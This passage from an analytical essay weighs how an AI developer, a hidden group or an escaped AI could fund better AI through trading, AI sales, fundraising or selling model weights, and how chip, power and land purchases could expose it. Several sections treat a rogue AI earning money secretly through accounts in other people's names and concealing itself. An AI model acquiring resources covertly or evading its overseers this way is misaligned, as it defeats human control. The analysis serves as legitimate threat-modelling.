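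Hobart adds that trading on a pattern both weakens it and hides it from others. Suppose a large, careless seller usually pushes a share's price down by 1 percent before it recovers. A trader who notices this starts buying when the price has fallen by half a percent, so it stops falling there. Anyone who later studies the price history sees only the smaller drop and may conclude that there was never a pattern. To understand the market fully, an AI would have to work out what prices would have been if thousands of other traders had not already exploited such patterns.

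A trader also has to decide how aggressively to trade on a pattern before others copy it. In Hobart's example, an aggressive approach makes $1 million a year with a 50 percent chance of being copied each year, and a cautious one makes $500,000 a year with a 20 percent chance. If the income stops once somebody copies the trade, the aggressive approach lasts two years on average and earns $2 million, while the cautious one lasts five years and earns $2.5 million. But the cautious approach's average total earnings only pull ahead in the eighth year. An actor racing to build better AI would probably choose the aggressive approach, which other traders would also notice sooner.

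Hobart mainly argues that such skill would probably be more valuable outside trading. The largest American fortunes come mostly from owning software companies, particularly those that sell advertising. An AI that could predict how a portfolio manager will react to a trade could probably also persuade that manager, and millions of other people, to buy things.

Liang's companies fit this argument. In September 2026 DeepSeek's revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. DeepSeek had earned almost nothing a year earlier. The new rate is higher than High-Flyer's estimated fees for all of 2025. Investors now value DeepSeek at about $92 billion.

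The American laboratories' sales have grown even more. By August 2026 Anthropic's revenue had passed an annual rate of $65 billion and OpenAI's had reached $40 billion, according to 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's growth had slowed, but its quarterly revenue still rose by 48 percent between the second and third quarters. At that rate, revenue would grow almost fivefold in a year, while the actor in the growth example gains 66 percent.

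But a trading firm can keep most of what it wins as profit, while Anthropic spent slightly more than its revenue in the third quarter. Sales still pay for a laboratory's research computers and persuade investors to provide more money. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion in one round, more than 18 years of trading income at $6.6 billion a year. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round.

Mollick is right in the narrow sense that trading might be the fastest way to make the first million dollars. A trader does not have to find customers, build a product or persuade an investor, so the first profit can come within days. Trading probably would not be the fastest way to make the first $10 billion unless the actor already had a lot of capital.

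An AI system that has escaped from its developer has another option, because it could sell itself. Xu, in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, argues that the most valuable thing such an AI has is its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The argument, which draws on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, uses an imaginary AI that cost $1 trillion to train:

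1. A company that alone controls the AI can expect to earn between one and three times its training cost.
2. If a competitor gets the same AI, competition halves the total profit.
3. The competitor expects to win between 10 and 50 percent of the market.

The weights are then worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to the competitor. (Xu's upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out one of the halvings.) But the AI would give up its lead by selling its weights. The buyer would have to know what it was buying and could then build an even better system.

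| Source of money | Speed | Possible size | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | First profit within days, but years to build up capital | Probably billions of dollars a year | Brokers and tax officials see the profit but may not know about the AI |
| Selling AI services | Months or years to find customers | $17.0 billion in one quarter for Anthropic | Customers and rivals can test the AI |
| Raising capital | Usually months | $122 billion in one round for OpenAI | Investors examine the finances and ask about the technology |
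| Selling the weights | One deal | Perhaps hundreds of billions for a very expensive model | The buyer gets the AI itself |

### Who would choose to trade

An established laboratory, the kind of actor Mollick's claim is about, has the least reason to trade. It can sell a weaker model and keep its best one secret, so that customers and investors pay for its research without knowing how far ahead it is. It would have to mislead its investors to hide a very large lead, and unexplained trading profits would make that harder.

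As far as anyone knows, the leading laboratories have chosen to sell AI and raise capital rather than trade. This is only weak evidence that trading pays less, because their models may not trade well enough yet, or their managers may not want the legal risk.

A state can tax and borrow, so it has little need to trade unless it is hiding the project from its legislature or sanctions have cut it off from foreign loans. Sanctions would also make it harder to open accounts abroad.

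Trading suits a small group with a secret AI much better. Such a group can't sell the AI openly, and an investor would want to see it. The group may also need far less money than the large laboratories. The founders of TGS gave away an average of about $500 million a year, almost three times what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in 2025. A group with TGS's income could therefore run a serious research programme, though not one on the scale of OpenAI's.

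An AI system acting alone has even fewer alternatives. It can't sign a contract with an investor, and selling AI services under its own name would reveal that it exists. It could do ordinary online work through accounts in other people's names, as the Omega team does in Tegmark's story, but the income from each task is small. Trading pays more per decision and requires no contact with customers.

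Trading is therefore most useful early, when a few hundred million dollars makes a big difference and the actor has nothing it can show to investors. High-Flyer's money supported DeepSeek at that stage. By the time DeepSeek needed billions, it had published models that convinced investors to fund it. A hidden actor would also come to need billions, but it could not publish its models to attract investors.

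### How spending can give the actor away

The actor can trade with millions of people across thousands of markets, but only a few companies sell what it needs to build better AI. Nvidia dominates the supply of advanced AI chips. A supplier can ask how an unfamiliar customer plans to use a billion dollars of hardware, and export laws may require the supplier to find out where the chips will go.

DeepSeek attracted this kind of attention in February 2025, when American officials were reportedly investigating whether it had obtained Nvidia chips through Singapore in violation of export restrictions. Singapore accounted for about 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to Caproasia. The investigation concerned DeepSeek's purchases rather than how High-Flyer had earned the money for them.

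Electricity and buildings are at least as hard to hide. At Huang's prices, $6.6 billion buys a data centre of about 120 megawatts, which uses as much electricity as roughly 100,000 average American homes. The local power company has to agree to supply it, officials usually have to approve the building, and anyone can see it from the air. Even buying the land can attract attention. The property press reported TGS's purchase of a data-centre site in California.

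Renting computers avoids the building work, and a company that is willing to pay can get a great deal of capacity this way. Anthropic rented $5 billion of short-term computing in a single quarter, which helped take it from an operating profit of $974 million the quarter before to a loss. The owner of the computers also knows who is paying and how much computing they use, even if it can't see what they are training.

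More money does not always buy more chips. If factories have already sold their output for the coming year, a new buyer has to wait or outbid someone else. DeepSeek's larger funding round was partly a response to rising chip prices. A hidden actor that bids aggressively may pay more and attract rivals' attention, since they need the same chips and watch the market closely.

An established laboratory can hide its purchases most easily, since everyone expects it to buy chips and build data centres. But it would have difficulty explaining the money to its auditors. A laboratory that wants to sell shares to the public must also publish its accounts, as Anthropic did in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The public would then see the trading profits.

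Private fundraising can reveal some of a laboratory's finances even when the laboratory says nothing. DeepSeek did not announce who had invested in its second round, but Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* named many of the investors in November 2026 from Chinese company registration records. A hidden actor that made its money by trading would avoid this kind of exposure, but buying chips would still expose it.

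### Uses that need less hardware

Some ways to improve AI require little equipment. The actor could hire researchers, license data or pay experts to write difficult problems and solutions for its models to learn from. A hundred researchers at $2 million a year each would cost $200 million, or 3 percent of the $6.6 billion annual income. But each new employee might talk, and rivals notice when well-known researchers leave for an unknown company.

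A superior AI would also change what is worth buying. If it can do the work of a good researcher, the actor needs fewer people and more computers to run copies of it. Computing power is then the main limit on the actor's progress, so computers are the most useful purchase, but they are also the most conspicuous one.

The actor could invest in other companies instead. DeepSeek bought 2.31 percent of the robot maker Unitree before its shares began trading in Shanghai and promised to hold the stake for 36 months, three times as long as most other strategic investors in the deal. Such a stake might lead to closer cooperation with a supplier, but it does not by itself make the investor's AI more capable, and a small shareholder has little say in what the company does.

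Money can also buy political influence, for instance by funding a campaign against new AI regulation, which might protect the actor's existing lead. But lobbying and political donations are often public, and journalists often try to find out who is behind them.

Finally, the actor could save the money until it no longer needs secrecy. Five years of profits at $6.6 billion a year would total $33 billion, about as much as OpenAI spent in 2025. The actor could then reveal its AI and buy chips openly. But it would have gone without those chips for five years while its rivals kept building, and it might no longer be ahead.
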